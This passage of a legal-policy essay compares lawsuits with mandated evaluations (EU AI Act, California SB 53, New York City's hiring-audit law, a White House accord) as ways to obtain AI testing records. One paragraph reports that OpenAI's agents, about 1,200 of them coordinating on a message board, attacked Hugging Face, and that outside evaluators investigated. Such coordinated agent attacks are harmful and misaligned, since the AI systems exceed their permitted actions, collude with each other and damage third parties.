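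Four documents from November 2022 to July 2023 are more direct evidence. By then, Meta faced a large group of federal suits over teenagers' mental health. According to D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), in two of the documents researchers pass on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of the legal risk. The fourth is about a presentation to executives on harmful content.

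Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and expressly did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that the discussions were routine and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

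Two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents in January 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court considered employees' sworn statements and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court, in Los Angeles, held that advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

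Under the Los Angeles ruling, a plaintiff can tell a jury that a company never ran a study, but can't find out whether its lawyers advised against it. This makes it very hard to prove that fear of liability led a company to test less. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the District of Columbia's highest court let Williams's order stand in July 2026, but only because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it overturned.

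More evidence emerged at the August trial in Oakland. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce the "litigation exposure risk" of Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, who testified that he hadn't known about the removal. Fear of liability apparently kept an existing result from the person best placed to act on it. Keeping him uninformed may also have helped Meta resist punitive damages, which in California depend on senior managers' involvement.

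Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to documents unsealed in October. A company can turn down a study for many reasons, so the refusals alone don't show that lawsuits were the cause. TechDefused reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, has said the research teams seem to have lost their earlier freedom, but that is one person's impression.

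This is fairly strong evidence that legal risk led Meta's lawyers to intervene in particular studies, but nobody has shown how much research Meta would have done without the lawsuits.

### Evidence about AI developers

The clearest AI example of litigation discouraging testing is still *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which Idaho's lawyers advised the state to stop testing its care-budget tool. There is no comparable record of an AI company canceling a safety test for fear of a lawsuit.

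Predictions differ on whether liability will lead companies to test more or less. After Meta lost two trials in March, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) said that researchers' work can become a liability. *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* (Eberly) summarizes the concern that AI companies will study their models' technical behavior but avoid studying harm to users. *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the verdicts were making companies refocus on children's safety, especially age checks. Both effects could occur, because a company can add a safeguard without measuring how much harm its product did before.

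Lawyers are also advising companies to handle sensitive work separately. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) recommends that companies create a controlled "lane" for using AI in investigations and other legal matters, and assume that prompts and outputs outside it are discoverable. The article is sponsored content by two litigators, so it shows what advice companies receive but not how many follow it.

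### Penalties for failing to test

The most direct remedy is to penalize companies for failing to test, though courts have been reluctant to treat a missing test as a separate wrong. There is no limit to the tests a developer could have run on a chatbot, and after an injury the relevant one looks obvious. A broad penalty might lead developers to run thousands of cheap tests whose results nobody studies. A penalty limited to inexpensive tests for well-known dangers would be fairer and easier to predict. But in the version of the model with uncertain repair costs, it would have to exceed $25 million to make testing worthwhile.

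### Rule 407 and later repairs

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair because a jury could treat it as an admission.

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death. In federal court, his family could not use the controls to prove that the earlier version was defective, but could use them for another purpose, such as showing that the controls were feasible if OpenAI disputed it. California's rule is narrower because the state's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would forgo an improvement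 and risk many more injuries just to keep evidence of the change out of one trial.

Rule 407 also protects testing much less than it protects repairs. It governs what a jury can hear, so plaintiffs can still obtain records of the repair in discovery. Federal appeals courts have generally held that it doesn't exclude tests and investigations after an accident, even if they lead to a repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), for example, a plaintiff could use a stress test that the manufacturer ran on a part after a crash. So if a developer investigates a death, the rule generally doesn't stop plaintiffs from using its findings at trial, though it does restrict evidence of any fix that follows.

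### A privilege for self-testing

In 1996, Congress created a limited privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A lender can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation, but it loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defense. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending matched pairs of applicants to a branch, so it doesn't cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring software might protect an experiment with invented résumés but not the selection rates of real applicants.

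In the illustrative model, a privilege without a duty to repair encourages testing but can discourage repairs. When repair costs are uncertain, the privilege would reduce the cost of testing from $6.5 million to $3.5 million, so the developer would test and fix the defects that are cheap to fix. But the privilege could make users less safe if the developer's engineers were going to run the test anyway and found a defect that costs $30 million to fix. If the result is discoverable, leaving the defect costs $50 million on average, so the developer fixes it. If the result is privileged, leaving the defect costs only $20 million, so the developer doesn't fix it and users remain in danger.

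Requiring a repair, as the lending law does, largely solves that problem. But people the product has already injured still lose evidence so that future users will be safer. That may be reasonable if they can get the applicant data or test the old model themselves. It would be very unfair to plaintiffs like those in *Mobley*, who have had trouble getting either.

Experience with environmental audits suggests that reducing penalties for self-reported problems may have limited benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared those violations with the ones the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A company may use the reduced fines for small problems and still avoid looking for large ones.

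### Defenses for companies that test

A legislature can also reward testing with a defense, often called a safe harbor. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. But only the state attorney general can enforce that law, so the defense does not help against an injured user's tort claim. Ohio went further for data breaches in 2018 by giving businesses a defense to tort claims if their security programs follow a recognized standard. In Massachusetts, an employer has a defense to a pay discrimination claim if it reviewed its pay practices in good faith within the previous three years and made reasonable progress toward closing any gaps. The Massachusetts approach suits AI better than a defense for testing alone because it also requires progress.

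Companies may stop testing once they meet the standard. Polinsky and Shavell mention that federal rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An AI standard could become outdated within months, and a developer could train its model to pass the specified test.

A defense that is too broad can also block the lawsuits that uncover records. For nearly three decades, a Michigan law protected makers of federally approved drugs from most product liability suits, so residents generally could not sue over the painkiller Vioxx. The state repealed the law in 2023.

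A defense is much better than a privilege for getting access to records, because a company must show its tests to claim the defense, and may have to include tests with bad results. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case, music publishers wanted to use their own investigation of Anthropic's chatbot as evidence. According to Cox and Dabdoub, the court made them hand over the prompts and outputs from their unsuccessful attempts too. An AI developer with mixed results might therefore give up the defense to keep the bad ones private.

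## Lawsuits compared with mandated evaluations

In a lawsuit, a developer can keep bad test results private by giving up a legal defense, but this doesn't work if a law requires the test and specifies who must receive the results. Few laws do both, and those that cover the most capable AI models require most of the details to go to officials rather than the public.

### Testing duties for the most capable models

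The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, must document how it tested the model and what it found, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

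These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than thirty providers, which risk a fine if their answers are misleading, according to a Spanish blog post (TIC's en la Web 2026, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could even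 recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but it does not appear to have done so yet.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, send the AI Office a report with test results before they release a model with systemic risk. They usually also need an independent evaluator. But they have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and officials must protect trade secrets. The AI Office may therefore know far more about a model than an injured user can learn.

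California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A developer of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and a summary of those assessments when it releases a new model. The law lets the developer choose its own tests, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about the risks.

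Publication lets outsiders check a developer's promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework.

SB 53 also keeps a lot confidential. Developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't get these summaries through a records request. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish and that the state leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports.

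New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Neither state's law would have made OpenAI test how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Another California law, SB 243, comes closer. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and it lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

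### New York City's hiring audits

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which will cover hiring tools. According to a Chinese report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the rules will now apply to standalone systems from December 2, 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Even then, developers of hiring tools will mostly assess their own products.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. Employers must also publish the tool's selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. The required audits don't cover age or disability,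 so they would not help with Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Most of the other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgment. An employer can decide for itself that recruiters have the final say, and so publish nothing. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one the law doesn't cover. The study is good evidence that applicants can rarely find an audit, but not of how many employers broke the law.

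Some employers may not publish their results because they fear lawsuits. A low published ratio comes close to providing the first step of a disparate impact claim, so an employer with bad results has a strong reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which handles enforcement, had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 hotline, and three-quarters never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

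The fines are not trivial on paper. They run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. An unaudited tool could therefore cost an employer up to

$$500 + 364 \times 1{,}500 = 546{,}500$$

dollars in its first year. But if the chance of getting caught is 1%, the expected fine is at most about $5,500. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants often don't know that a tool rejected them.

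A mandate can work much better when companies must report directly to a regulator that investigates. In 2021, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, ordered carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covered 956 crashes, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA opened another inquiry four months later because it doubted the fix was adequate. Still, the agency had learned about a pattern across Tesla's whole fleet, which the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could not easily have established from one crash.

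### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The federal government has no comparable requirement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and relies instead on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

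Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. A committee of independent directors should meet by the January date to review compliance, though The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" for this. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define their own oversight. That seems right, since a company can choose the auditor and the question the auditor answers.

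Some developers have voluntarily gone further. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

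The redactions can remove important evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

But voluntary access can be fast. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the two nonprofits used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how about 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings in August, about six weeks after the attack and before Iowa or California had sued. But OpenAI didn't have to invite them, and a company with more to hide might not have done so.

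### The suit over the federal testing rules

The government also tests some models before release, but it has refused to publish its rules. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new frontier model (Executive Order 14409). An official said on August 3 that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

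Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to request federal records, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It is seeking the text of the framework, the legal basis for it and the identities of the companies involved. It is not seeking any model's test results, so even a complete win would reveal only the rules.

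The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed very little. The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

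The government cites, among other grounds, the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the August official's reported remark that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions.

FOIA is also slow. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

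A company can't use FOIA's exemptions to resist discovery, so a plaintiff might get test results from a developer even if the government won't release them. But the government can intervene to protect state secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military plane asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed nothing important about the secret equipment on board. If federal testing of AI models stays partly classified, the government could block a plaintiff's request on the same grounds.

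### A comparison

| | Lawsuits | Mandated evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the harm, often by years: *Mobley* took 39 months to produce a ruling on privilege | Often before use: Local Law 144 requires an audit within the previous year |
| Systems covered | The defendant's: *Benavides* concerned one Tesla | All that fit a definition: the AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations |
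| Comparability | Poor: in the OpenAI copyright suits, the parties negotiated their own search method | Good when the law sets the measure, as Local Law 144 does; poor under SB 53, which lets developers choose |
| Depth of access | Raw results, emails and testimony: Tesla produced about 123,000 pages in the Garcia and Alcala suit | Often summaries, as under SB 53, though the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and its source code |
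| Audience | Mostly lawyers and experts, under protective orders like the one in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* | The public for Local Law 144 audits; officials for SB 53 reports on internal use |
| Cost | High for each case: in the MiDAS litigation, a state agency put one privilege review at $1.5 million | Companies pay, and can share: several employers may use one Local Law 144 audit of a vendor's tool |
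| Penalty for false or missing evidence | From legal fees, as in *Benavides*, to default judgment under Rule 37 | From $500 or less under Local Law 144 to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act |

The right-hand column describes what the laws allow or require, but the Comptroller's findings show that little of this may happen in practice. Similarly, a plaintiff whose case ends early or goes to arbitration may get none of the access described in the lawsuit column.

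### Required records as evidence

Mandates and lawsuits also affect each other. In *Mobley*, the magistrate judge treated the fact that Workday had not submitted its bias tests to a regulator as a point in favor of privilege, but ordered the company to produce workforce records it had prepared for the government. Maatman and colleagues read the ruling as protecting tests done for legal advice "as opposed to a business or regulatory compliance purpose", and advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing.

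That advice works less well when a law requires the test. A company can hardly argue that it ran a test mainly to get legal advice if it had to run the test anyway. Work-product protection is also hard to claim, because the committee that drafted the federal rule excluded material prepared under "public requirements unrelated to litigation". A plaintiff can therefore often get the records of a required test when those of a similar voluntary test would stay privileged. The lawyers' advice about the results would still be protected.

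The laws on frontier models could help plaintiffs obtain testing records even though they keep much of this information from the public. SB 53 exempts some reports from public records requests but does not make them privileged in court. If developers redact a document, the law also requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. A family suing OpenAI could ask for those versions, or for everything the company has sent to the EU's AI Office. The company has already collected and organized those files, so it would struggle to argue that producing them is too burdensome. The family would still have to show that the files are relevant, which is hard for a report about biological weapons.

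Foreign claimants can sometimes use American discovery too. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal court may order a company in the United States to produce evidence for a proceeding abroad, in that case a complaint to the European Commission. A European user whose own courts offer little disclosure could try this against a developer in California. Judges may refuse such requests, as the trial court eventually did with AMD's.

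Records that companies must file with the government can become public. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor* that the government could not withhold federal contractors' workforce reports from journalists as confidential commercial information.

### The end of contractors' affirmative-action records

A government can also stop requiring the records. Since 1965, Executive Order 11246 had barred federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take affirmative action. Larger contractors had to write a plan every year and check their hiring for disparities by race and sex. Workday's contractor documents may help Mobley because of those checks.

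President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and gave contractors 90 days to stop following it. The revocation doesn't erase existing records. Workday has had to preserve its records since Mobley sued, so his lawyers should be able to get them for most of the period in dispute. A contractor that rejects someone in 2026 may have written no plan and run no analysis that year. Contractors' duties toward disabled workers and veterans survived because they come from statutes, but they barely cover race or sex.

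### When a mandate blocks the evidence or the suit

Congress sometimes requires safety data and also keeps it out of court. States that want federal money to fix dangerous roads have to identify the hazards, and a federal statute bars plaintiffs from obtaining or using data compiled for that purpose. Ignacio Guillen's wife died at an intersection for which a county in Washington State had sought this money. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but read it narrowly, so police reports collected for ordinary law enforcement remained available. The statute encourages officials to be candid about dangerous roads, but it also makes it harder for people injured on them to prove what officials knew.

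A mandate can also block a lawsuit entirely. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law over the design or warnings, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed review. If Congress gave approved AI models the same protection, the regulator would have the test results, but injured users would lose their main way to get them. This would make sense only if the review were as demanding as the FDA's, and the voluntary federal framework does not appear to be.

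In other cases, a mandate makes a lawsuit easier. Many American courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and European courts are supposed to presume a defect when a product breaks a relevant safety rule. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards also already influence what American courts consider reasonable care. By that reasoning, plaintiffs could use the minimum standards due in January under the White House accord against a company that ignores them, even though the accord is voluntary.

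### The case for lawsuits

A plaintiff doesn't need an agency's permission to look for evidence. Private suits under Title VII continued while the EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, New York City barely enforced its audit law, and one presidential order ended six decades of contractor records. An agency may also depend on the companies it regulates for information or expertise, or come to share their outlook, which critics call capture. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court wrote that suits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

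Litigation also has weaknesses. Plaintiffs' lawyers can have reasons to keep evidence from the public, as they did in the Firestone cases. Legislatures and courts can also restrict private claims, so lawsuits are still subject to politics, although a single official usually can't end them alone.

Testimony under oath is a stronger advantage of lawsuits. A required report covers the items on its form, while a lawyer can ask an engineer why a test ended early and then compare the answer with the engineer's emails. In the Garcia and Alcala suit, a witness's testimony exposed Tesla's supposedly missing incident reports. Regulators can demand documents and testimony too, but an agency that oversees dozens of companies will rarely spend years on one product.

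Disclosure laws are also more vulnerable to constitutional challenges than discovery is. xAI has sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Sokhansanj considers the claims difficult to win, but notes that the free-speech argument would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. A court that orders discovery can largely avoid both problems by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see the documents.

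### The case for mandates

A lawsuit requires an injured person who knows about the injury. Suppose a biased hiring tool lowers the chance of getting a job from 5% to 4% for a million older applicants. They lose 10,000 jobs as a result, but only about one in 96 of the rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired, and nobody can tell which ones. Few of them would sue. If the law required an audit to compare results by age, the audit would reveal the gap immediately.

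Class actions can make small losses worth suing over by combining them. They have been harder to bring since *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. If all those managers had used the same AI tool, the class would have had a much better common question. But someone would still have had to suspect the tool before anyone could sue.

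Some people can't sue even after they learn of a risk. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not seek damages in federal court because the bureau had not sent their reports to any business, though a regulator could have acted for everyone flagged.

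Mandated evaluations have the greatest advantage over lawsuits when the potential harm is catastrophic. Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where the damage from an accident could exceed what the whole industry can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $50 million because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore has little financial reason to buy a $200 million safety test that would prevent the disaster, even though the test would avert $1 billion in expected harm. Requiring insurance would reduce this gap, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

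A court can also order a company to stop before anyone is hurt. In November, four nonprofits sued five AI developers to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They rely on California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice it challenges, so the nonprofits may be able to bring the case.

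The nonprofits would have a much harder time winning a freeze. No statute specifies which tests a frontier model must pass or how much risk is acceptable, and the companies would argue that a legislature should decide these questions. The nonprofits might still get test records from all five developers at once if their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.
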